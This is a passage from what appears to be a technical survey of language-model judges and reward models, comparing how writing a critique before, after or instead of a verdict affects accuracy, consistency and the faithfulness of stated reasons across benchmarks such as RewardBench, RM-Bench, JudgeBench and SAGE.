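| Reward for the verdict | 75.5 | 46.9 | 88.1 | 29.0 | 65.7 | 45.7 |
| Reward only if verdict and reasons are right | 76.3 | 29.2 | 92.0 | 14.6 | 65.7 | 26.9 |

Training on verdicts raised accuracy slightly on all three benchmarks but made the reasons worse on all three. Rewarding good reasons then cut spurious correctness on PPE, a benchmark of human preferences, by almost 19 points without changing accuracy. On RewardBench 2, the same change raised accuracy by 3.9 points. With the 8-billion-parameter version, spurious correctness fell by 4 to 12 points and accuracy moved by at most 0.6. If verdicts followed closely from the stated reasons, such large improvements in the reasons should have affected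 accuracy more.

The reasons mattered more when Lai and colleagues used the judges to train other models. Models trained with the judges that had learned to give good reasons averaged about two points higher across eight benchmarks.

### Do better critiques and better verdicts go together?

In Wang, Liu and colleagues' experiment, the combined reward raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 70.0% to 79.1% for a 14-billion-parameter judge and from 75.7% to 82.0% for a 30-billion-parameter one. On RM-Bench, the gains were 3.1 and 2.2 points. However, the combined reward drew on human explanations that the other judges did not receive, so it supplied extra information about what makes an answer good.

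Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, extend this kind of training to data without human explanations. They had 60,000 preference pairs, of which 12,000 came with human critiques. From those 12,000, a helper model learned to write a checklist of the points a good critique of each pair should cover. A second helper marks each point as correctly covered, missing or misstated. With m, u and e as the three counts, the quality of a critique is

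$$q=\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

If a critique covers three of five points, omits one and misstates one, its quality q is 6/9, or about 0.67. The judge's reward is 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 plus a multiple of q for a right one. When all the critiques of a pair lead to the wrong verdict, the judge revises one of them using the checklist, and training uses the revision if its verdict is right.

This raised average accuracy across seven benchmarks from 65.9% with ordinary GRPO to 69.2% for a judge based on Qwen3-4B, and from 67.4% to 70.3% for one based on Gemma3-12B. In their rerun of the rationale-consistency reward, the judges did no better than with ordinary GRPO, but those judges could train on only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques.

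Li and colleagues also tested versions of the method with parts removed, and measured critique quality in two ways. The first is agreement with human critiques on items where all the compared judges gave the right verdict, measured by an F1 score that penalizes both missed and unmatched points. The second is the share of unreliable critiques, meaning those that reach the right verdict but whose main arguments agree with the human critique by half or less. The table lists the versions of the Gemma judge in order of accuracy.

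| Version | Average accuracy | Agreement with human critiques | Unreliable critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.3 | 19.4 | 17.1 |
| No revision of failed critiques | 69.3 | 18.2 | 19.9 |
| No reward for critique quality | 68.2 | 15.0 | 25.8 |
| Checklists used only on pairs with human critiques | 67.4 | 17.4 | 22.1 |
| Checklist writer not updated during training | 66.7 | 16.4 | 23.0 |

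The full method has both the best critiques and the most accurate verdicts, but among the other versions, better critiques did not always come with more accurate verdicts. Removing the reward for critique quality produced the worst critiques, yet that version's verdicts were more accurate than those of two other versions. The version in the last row was slightly less accurate than ordinary GRPO, so rewarding a judge for matching an outdated checklist may be worse than not rewarding its critiques at all.

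When Li and colleagues raised the number of human critiques in steps from 0 to 12,000 and kept the 60,000 labels fixed, critique quality and accuracy both rose. The different training methods produced critiques of similar length, so the gain over other critique-writing judges doesn't come from longer critiques.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, score critiques without reference explanations. They check whether a critique's claims are supported, whether it covers the important differences between the answers, and whether its claims justify its verdict. They then train the judge with DPO on 8,000 examples. In about 3,000 of these, both critiques reach the right verdict and differ only in quality, so preferring one teaches the judge nothing new about which answer won.

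This raised the accuracy of a Qwen3-8B judge on RM-Bench to 76.2%, compared with 73.5% from training on verdicts alone. Accuracy rose from 48.3% to 52.0% on JudgeBench, where a verdict counts only if it is right in both answer orders. A Llama judge gained 3.7 points on RM-Bench and 3.5 on JudgeBench. GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote three of the eight candidate critiques for each pair. If its critiques usually scored highest, Sun and colleagues' judges may have learned more from it than the baselines did.

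### Broad critiques and deep critiques

The best kind of critique depends on what the judge has to decide. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained judges from Qwen3-8B-Base to write critiques with different structures. A broad critique combines criteria, such as accuracy, clarity and tone, from several independently written critiques. In a deep critique, the judge first solves the task, then uses its solution to judge the answers on at most three criteria. Their combined model, Mix-GRM, learned to write broad critiques for questions of preference and deep ones for questions with a correct answer. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over five benchmarks.

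| Critiques in training | Preference, supervised | Correctness, supervised | Preference, after GRPO | Correctness, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Broad | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Deep | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Mix-GRM | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

After supervised training, broad critiques raised accuracy on preference tasks and lowered it on correctness tasks, and deep critiques did the opposite. We would expect this if the judge uses its critique, because a broad critique compares qualities such as tone and clarity, which can help the judge decide which of two stories is more enjoyable but won't reveal a wrong sum. A deep critique works out a solution, which helps with the sum but not the stories.

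Results on individual benchmarks differed from the averages. Deep critiques lowered preference accuracy by 10.4 points on RMB but raised it by 7.3 on RM-Bench. After reinforcement learning, deep critiques no longer lowered preference accuracy, while broad critiques lowered accuracy on correctness by 4.9 points, up from before. The GRPO reward depended only on the verdict, so it may have led the judges to adapt their critiques to the task. A judge restricted to broad critiques in its earlier training would have had less scope to do so.

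The effects of a critique's structure and its source are hard to separate here too, because deep critiques in the training data contain worked solutions. Even so, the results make it unlikely that length alone is enough.

### Editing the critique before the verdict

In all the training experiments, as with Critique-out-Loud, training on better critiques may have improved the network itself. Editing a trained judge's critique would avoid this problem, because the network and the answer being judged would stay the same.

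Researchers already test language models that solve problems by editing their written reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments that cut Claude models' reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it. Each of these edits would test something different if applied to a judge's critique.

| Edit | What stays the same | What a changed verdict would show |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the critique short | The critique up to that point | The judge had not yet settled on its verdict |
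| Plant an error | The length and most of the wording | The verdict depends on the altered step |
| Paraphrase the critique | The meaning | The verdict depends on the wording |
| Insert a critique of another answer | The answer under review | The verdict follows the critique more than the answer |

In the earlier rice example, the judge writes a correct critique that calculates 75 grams per person, and it accepts the answer of 750 grams for ten people. An experimenter then changes 75 to 65 in the critique, which makes the total 650. If the probability of Yes falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the verdict depends on the calculation. If it stays at 0.9, the judge may have decided before it wrote anything. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this a pre-committed answer, and notes that some models give the same answer even when an incorrect argument replaces their own.

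The judge may also have detected the planted error and disregarded it. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that inserting sentences written by hand or taken from another model had almost no effect on what a model did next. Substituting a sentence the model had generated itself had much larger effects. The sentences from outside the model often didn't fit the surrounding reasoning, and the model disregarded or overrode them. An edit that leaves the verdict unchanged is therefore weak evidence that the critique doesn't matter.

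Majority voting comes close to the better version of this test. When a judge writes 32 critiques of one answer, the network and the answer stay the same, so only differences between the critiques can change the probability of Yes. In *Generative Verifiers*, averaging these probabilities made the judge more accurate than using a single critique, so the probabilities must have varied, and the verdicts depended on the text. This doesn't show which part of the text mattered. It could have been a recomputed sum or an opening sentence that already stated the verdict.

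*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes a test in which a judge compares two summaries and the experimenters change only the labels that indicate whether a language model wrote them. If the ranking changes with the labels but the explanation covers only the quality of the summaries, the explanation leaves out what decided the verdict.

### Putting the explanation after the verdict

A language model writes from left to right, so nothing it writes after the verdict can affect the verdict. A judge that writes its verdict first can learn from the same critiques as a judge that writes its critique first, and can produce the same amount of text, but it can't use its critique to decide. Comparing the two therefore separates the effect of reasoning before the verdict from the effect of being able to explain it.

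*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods: giving the critique before the verdict, giving the verdict before the critique, and giving the verdict alone. The judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met written criteria. A majority vote of three stronger models supplied the correct verdicts. Giving the verdict before the critique was the most accurate method in five of eight settings and the best for training other models in 12 of 16 settings.

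The advantage in training other models was largest with the smaller judge. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate critique can anchor a weak judge's verdict. If so, the verdict does depend on the critique, which makes it worse. The change in order also made the judges more lenient. They accepted more of the answers that met a criterion, but also more of those that didn't, so leniency may explain part of the gain in accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B normally reasons privately before it writes any output, so its verdict may follow some reasoning in either order.

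In seven of the eight settings, the critique supported the verdict more often when the verdict came first. A judge that has already given its verdict can write a critique to fit it, so agreement between the two is poor evidence that the critique led to the verdict.

These judges were only prompted, so the experiment doesn't show where a trained judge's accuracy comes from. To test that, one could train two judges on the same critiques and labels, one with the critique before the verdict and one with it after. If both were equally accurate, the gain would come from learning to write critiques, as it seems to for the image-editing model that trained on critiques and scored without them. If the judge that wrote its critique first were more accurate, the critique, or at least the extra computation of writing it, must have helped.

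## Where does reasoning before scoring lower accuracy?

Reasoning lowers accuracy most clearly when a judge without special training scores one answer at a time. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested four language models this way, and all four were more accurate on RewardBench without an explanation. When the same models chose between two answers, three of them did better with an explanation. Reasoning usually makes trained judges more accurate, though it clearly lowered accuracy with some training recipes. Some leaderboard results also appear to show reasoning lowering accuracy, but the models compared differ in much more than whether they reason.

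### Scoring one answer at a time

The four judges were GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Prometheus-2-7B, an open model trained to evaluate text. Each one judged the same answers with and without writing a brief explanation first. The researchers used RewardBench and MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human judgments. They kept only the 1,132 MT-Bench comparisons on which all the human judges agreed.

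In one setting, the judge gives a single answer a score from 1 to 9. The researchers took the average of the nine possible scores, weighted by the probability of each number token:

$$\bar s=\sum_{k=1}^{9}k\,p(k\mid x,y)$$

In another setting, the judge picks the better of two answers, with every pair shown in both orders. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in percent.

| Judge | Scores one answer, explains first | Scores one answer, no explanation | Picks the better of two, explains first | Picks the better of two, no explanation |
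|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4 | 88.0 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7 | 79.3 | 74.2 | 68.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.8 | 72.1 | 63.9 | 59.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6 | 75.2 | 69.7 | 48.8 |

Explaining before scoring lowered the three smaller judges' accuracy by 6.6 to 10.6 points when they scored one answer at a time, but lowered GPT-4o's by only 0.6. On MT-Bench, it lowered the smaller judges' accuracy by 2.8 to 11.4 points and raised GPT-4o's by 0.4.

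When the smaller judges had to pick a winner, explaining first raised their accuracy instead. Without an explanation, Prometheus did no better than guessing on RewardBench and scored only 33.4% on MT-Bench, probably because it had learned to write feedback before every verdict. Llama and Mistral had no such training, but they also lost about five points on RewardBench when they didn't explain first.

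On RewardBench's reasoning items, Llama's accuracy when scoring one answer at a time was 81.9% without an explanation and 70.2% with one. But when it picked the better of two answers, explaining first raised its accuracy on the same items from 64.6% to 78.3%. Formatting shared by the correct solutions to the mathematics items may partly explain the drop in single-answer scoring. A model that scores without explaining can reward that formatting, while writing an explanation shifts its judgment toward the mathematics, which a small model often gets wrong.

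Extra text also lowered GPT-4o's accuracy when it ranked whole lists of answers. On RM-Bench, which has six answers per prompt, its accuracy was 69.4% when it wrote the ranking directly and 61.7% when it first wrote its preference for every pair. GPT-4o gave no reasons for those preferences, so this result is only weak evidence that critiques lower accuracy.

### How an explanation hides small differences

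Wang, Zhang and Choi attribute the losses in scoring to what they call sharpening. Suppose a judge splits its probability between a 7 and an 8 for each of two good answers. It gives the 8 a probability of 0.4 for the first answer and 0.2 for the second, so the average scores are 7.4 and 7.2, and the first answer wins. Now suppose the judge first writes that each answer is good but has minor gaps, and then gives the 7 a probability of 0.99 both times. The two answers tie.

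A standard identity from probability theory shows where the information goes. If the judge could write many different explanations c, the variance of its score s would have two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s)=\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}(s\mid c)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_c\big(\mathbb{E}[s\mid c]\big)$$

The uncertainty in a judge's score has two parts. The first is the uncertainty that remains after the judge has written a particular explanation, and the second is how much the score would change from one explanation to another. A single explanation shows only the first part, which is often close to zero.

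The measurements fit this account. Explaining first reduced the average standard deviation of scores on the nine-point scale from about 0.8 points to 0.3 for GPT-4o, and from about 0.8 to 0.5 for Llama.

Using the single most probable number as the score discards small differences whether or not the judge explains. With this method, removing the explanation raised accuracy on RewardBench by only 1.4 points on average, compared with 6.5 points with the weighted average. Most of the benefit therefore came from small differences between scores. Without explanations, Llama's most probable scores tied on 35% of the pairs, and the weighted average ranked 69% of those pairs correctly.

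However, sharpening can't fully explain the loss of accuracy. The spread of GPT-4o's scores shrank more than Llama's did, yet GPT-4o lost far less accuracy. Llama's verdicts also became sharper when it explained its choice between two answers, but its accuracy rose. The benefit of writing an explanation can evidently outweigh the loss of small differences between scores.

A judge that averaged its scores over many explanations, as Zhang and colleagues' critique-writing judge did, would recover the second part of the variance. Wang, Zhang and Choi used one explanation per judgment, so their result doesn't apply to such judges.

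*Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking* (2025) proposes the same cause for a related task, scoring how relevant a passage is to a search query. After reasoning that a passage is relevant, the model almost always assigns relevance a very high probability, so its scores can't show which of two relevant passages is more relevant. A model trained to output only "true" or "false" may learn to express partial relevance in its probabilities.

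Graded scores don't always suffer from reasoning. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, prompted Qwen3-14B to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how close an agent was to completing tasks in five text-based environments. Their error measure is

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the estimated and the true progress. Turning reasoning on reduced the error from 0.424 to 0.349, which corresponds to a rise in correlation from roughly 0.64 to 0.76, and it helped in all five environments. Progress on these tasks depends on facts a judge can list, such as whether the mug is already in the cabinet. Reasoning can establish those facts, so it may add more information than sharpening removes.

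### Removing the explanation from 13 judges

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on 13 prompted judges, but measured consistency instead of accuracy. Their test, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each and needs no human labels. The judge compares every pair of answers in both orders and may declare a tie. The main measure is instability, the share of pairs for which swapping the order changes the verdict. A second measure counts how many verdicts would have to change to rank all six answers consistently.

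The six answers in the easy set come from models of very different ability, while those in the hard set all come from Gemini-2.5-Flash and so are closer in quality. The table gives instability in percent for seven of the judges, where lower is better.

| Judge | Easy, explains first | Easy, verdict only | Hard, explains first | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2 | 8.2 | 25.0 | 24.4 |
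| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3 | 15.2 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 46.7 | 34.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.0 | 14.1 | 46.0 | 41.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4 | 15.2 | 50.2 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2 | 18.0 | 41.3 | 64.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 | 36.4 | 57.3 | 62.5 |

Without the explanation, ten of the 13 judges became less consistent on the easy set and seven on the hard set. Feng, Wang and colleagues conclude that weaker judges need the explanation while some top models don't. The evidence for this is mixed, because GPT-4o-mini, one of the least consistent judges on the hard set, improved by more than eight points without an explanation, while GPT-5-Chat got slightly worse.

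Gemini-2.5-Pro is also a poor test of the claim because it is a reasoning model and may generate hidden reasoning even when the prompt forbids an explanation. DeepSeek-V3-0324 is a better test because it normally answers without hidden reasoning. Its instability on the hard set fell by almost 12 points.

The results for mathematics questions are especially lopsided. Without an explanation, 12 of the 13 judges were less consistent on the easy set, but nine were more consistent on the hard set. Six answers from one capable model will often reach the same result, so a tie may be the sensible verdict. An explanation could lead the judge to pick a winner based on a detail of presentation, and to pick a different one when the order of the answers changes.

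That possibility also exposes a weakness of the test, because a judge that called every pair a tie would score perfectly on both measures and be useless. Across the 13 judges, the less stable ones tended to have higher error rates on questions from RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But that correlation compares different judges, so it doesn't establish that a judge becomes more accurate when a new prompt makes it more consistent.

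### Leaderboard contrasts

*Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduces BR-RM, a judge that reasons in two turns. In the first turn, it selects a few criteria and notes possible problems with each answer. In the second, it rereads the answers with those problems in mind and gives a verdict. The paper compares BR-RM with published models, and the table gives accuracy in percent for six entries.

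| Model | Writes before scoring | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B | No | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 78.8 |
| Eurus-RM, 7B | No | 82.8 | 65.9 | 68.3 | 72.3 |
| SteerLM-RM, 70B | No | 88.8 | 52.5 | 58.2 | 66.5 |
| BR-RM, 14B | Yes | 92.1 | 85.9 | 74.7 | 84.2 |
| BR-RM, 8B | Yes | 91.0 | 85.0 | 71.8 | 82.6 |
| JudgeLRM, 7B | Yes | 75.2 | 64.7 | 53.1 | 64.3 |

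INF-ORM, a scalar-head model, scores three points higher than the larger BR-RM judge on RewardBench but 15 points lower on RM-Bench. JudgeLRM, a judge trained by reinforcement learning to reason, has a lower average than all nine scalar-head models in the full comparison. Neither result shows that reasoning lowers accuracy, because the models differ in size, base model and training data. A fair test would compare JudgeLRM with a version trained on the same data to give only its verdict.

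Results by difficulty on RM-Bench look like stronger evidence that reasoning hurts on easy pairs. Wu and colleagues compare published models and find that scalar-head models do better on easy pairs and generative judges do better on hard ones. *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives results for two models of similar size that both average 70.1% overall. Skywork-Reward, an 8-billion-parameter scalar-head model, scores 89.0% on easy pairs and 46.6% on hard ones, while the paper's own 7-billion-parameter reasoning judge scores 79.5% and 59.5%.

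In RM-Bench, a pair is "easy" when the correct answer is also the longer or more elaborately formatted one, and "hard" when the wrong answer has that advantage. A model that prefers polished answers regardless of content will therefore do well on easy pairs and badly on hard ones. Skywork-Reward's accuracy differs by 42 points between the two levels, compared with 20 for the reasoning judge. The reasoning judge's deficit on easy pairs may come from relying less on style, which is what developers want, rather than from overthinking simple questions.

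### Losses in trained judges

Wu and colleagues made a closer comparison on trained judges in an ablation. Besides their usual two-stage training, they tried reinforcement learning alone, without first training the judge to give immediate verdicts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, trained to answer immediately | 86.0 | 77.8 | 66.9 |
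| 4B, trained only to reason | 89.8 | 85.0 | 55.1 |
| 8B, trained to answer immediately | 87.8 | 80.1 | 64.4 |
| 8B, trained only to reason | 87.6 | 83.4 | 70.7 |

On JudgeBench, the smaller reasoning judge scored almost 12 points below the one that answered immediately, although it was well ahead on the other two benchmarks. According to Wu and colleagues, it often failed to reach a definite verdict. Training that began with immediate verdicts raised its score after reasoning to 69.4%. The judge therefore lost accuracy because it hadn't learned to finish its judgments, and better training fixed this. Feng, He and colleagues' judges did little better than guessing on mathematics after standard reinforcement learning, but they also recovered when trained with a different loss function.

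Adding more reasoning can also lower accuracy. Jiao and colleagues trained versions of their 14-billion-parameter judge that reason in one, two, three or four turns. Accuracy peaked at two turns on all three benchmarks and then fell. They suggest that with repeated checking the judge starts to flag subtle errors that aren't there, but they don't report how often this happens. They also didn't train a version with no reasoning, so we can't tell from this experiment whether four turns are worse than none.

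The next table collects the losses by benchmark. A negative number means that the judge that wrote more before its verdict was less accurate.

| Benchmark | Comparison | Change in points | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Wang, Zhang and Choi, scoring one answer | −10.6 to −0.6 | Matched, prompted judges |
| MT-Bench | Same | −11.4 to +0.4 | Matched, prompted judges |
| RM-Bench | GPT-4o ranking a list after judging pairs | −7.7 | Matched, but the added text is not a critique |
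| JudgeBench | Wu and colleagues, 4B, trained only to reason | −11.8 | Same base model and data, different training |
| UltraInteract | Mahan and colleagues, held-out pairs | About −4 | Same base model and labels, different training |
| Mathematics pairs | Feng, He and colleagues, pairwise GRPO against scalar head | −30.8 to −21.7 | Same base model and labels, different training |
| RewardBench | BR-RM 14B against INF-ORM 70B | −3.0 | Leaderboard |
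| RM-Bench, easy pairs | Xue and colleagues, 7B, against Skywork-Reward | −9.5 | Leaderboard |

SAGE is not in the table because it doesn't measure accuracy.

### Letting the judge skip its reasoning

If reasoning hurts on some pairs, a judge that skips it on those pairs should become more accurate as well as cheaper. Wu and colleagues let their judge decide from the probabilities of its first token. One measure of confidence is the gap between the two verdicts:

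$$C^I=\big|p(A)-p(B)\big|$$

The other measure is the average of −log p over the most probable tokens other than A and B. It is high when the judge gives those tokens almost no probability. The judge reasons only if both measures fall below their thresholds. Each threshold is the measure's average over the training examples that the judge judged correctly.

When it skipped reasoning on some pairs, the 8-billion-parameter judge scored 0.57 points higher on JudgeBench, 0.08 higher on RewardBench and 0.34 lower on RM-Bench than when it reasoned on every pair. The 4-billion-parameter judge scored between 0.05 and 0.14 points lower on each benchmark. Reasoning on the skipped pairs therefore did not measurably lower accuracy.

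Xue and colleagues report a real gain. Their model, E-GRM, answers five times without reasoning, using different sampling settings. Its confidence is the share of the five answers that agree:

$$\mathrm{Consensus}(x)=\frac{\text{count of the most common answer}}{5}$$

If at least four of the model's first five answers agree, it returns that answer. Otherwise it writes several chains of reasoning, and a small separate model scores them and picks the best. For example, the model would return 12 if its first answers were 12, 12, 12, 12 and 15, but it would write out reasoning if they were 12, 12, 12, 15 and 9.

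On MATH, E-GRM skipped reasoning for 58% of the problems. The table compares it with versions that lack one or both of its parts.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Operations (trillions) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full E-GRM | 78.4 | 15.7 | 2.2 |
| Reasons on every problem | 75.2 | 23.4 | 3.4 |
| Majority vote instead of the scoring model | 72.8 | 15.9 | 2.2 |
| Neither part | 69.1 | 23.7 | 3.6 |

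Skipping the reasoning raised accuracy by 3.2 points. It also used 33% fewer operations and 35% less time according to the paper's table, though the paper's text gives savings of 49% and 62%. Xue and colleagues attribute the accuracy gain to avoiding errors that arise in long reasoning about simple problems.

This result calls for caution because the experiment appears to measure whether the model solves problems correctly, not whether it judges other people's answers correctly. The skipped problems also get a vote among five answers, which could account for some of the gain. Finally, the paper reports 78.4% for a 14-billion-parameter model on MATH, a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, and a separate set of 500 reasoning problems, and three different experiments are unlikely to give identical results.

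### What could cause the losses

Researchers have proposed at least five causes of lower accuracy: errors in the critique, the loss of small differences between scores, too much reasoning about easy pairs, models that are too small to reason well, and labels that reflect taste.

There is good evidence that a bad critique can mislead a judge. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, critiques from weaker writers made some scalar-head models less accurate than they were without critiques. Jiao and colleagues found that removing the second turn from their 14-billion-parameter judge lowered its RMB score by 3.7 points. They report that, without that turn, the judge gave too much weight to minor flaws from its first reading. But no one has checked whether errors in the explanations caused the accuracy losses in Wang, Zhang and Choi's prompted judges. One could check those explanations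 for mistakes and see whether the losses come mainly from judgments with flawed explanations.

Comparing the weighted average with the most probable number directly tests the second cause. The results support that cause for judges that score one answer with a single explanation, but they have little relevance to pairwise judges that only have to name a winner.

Most of the evidence on easy pairs is against the idea that reasoning lowers accuracy there. Skipping reasoning on confident verdicts barely changed the accuracy of Wu and colleagues' judges. In SAGE, more judges needed the explanation on the easy set than on the hard one. Only the MATH experiment supports the idea, and it may not involve judging at all.

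Jiao and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter judge has a higher average than every scalar-head model they list, which is a counterexample to their argument that reasoning brings clear gains only in models with more than 14 billion parameters. On SAGE's hard set, training raised the instability of the 3-billion-parameter JudgeLRM from 68.7% to 75.7% but lowered that of M-Prometheus, which has the same base model, to 49.0%. Feng, Wang and colleagues suspect that JudgeLRM's training data taught it human biases and that noisy data misleads small models more easily. Good training can still work in a small model, though small size may worsen the effects of bad training.

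Labels that reflect taste limit the accuracy of any judge. Feng, Wang and colleagues had 20 graduate students judge answer pairs from 50 of the SAGE questions, with different people seeing the two orders of each pair. The students' verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones. If there are no ties and each person picks the more popular answer with probability q, two people disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). A disagreement rate of 33.2% then implies that q is about 0.79, so even a judge that always picked the more popular answer would match a single person's label on the hard pairs only about 79% of the time.

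This limit applies to every kind of judge, so it can't by itself explain why reasoning would lower accuracy. Reasoning may do worse because a verdict-only judge can learn the annotators' habits from the labels, such as a preference for a certain length or tone, while a judge that reasons applies criteria the annotators never used. Mix-GRM's results are compatible with this explanation, since before reinforcement learning, training on critiques that first solve the task lowered accuracy on questions of preference.

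Taste can't explain all the losses, though. Mahan and colleagues' reasoning judge fell behind on UltraInteract's technical problems. Wang, Zhang and Choi kept only unanimous judgments from MT-Bench, yet explaining first still lowered the accuracy of the three smaller judges by up to 11.4 points when they scored one answer at a time.
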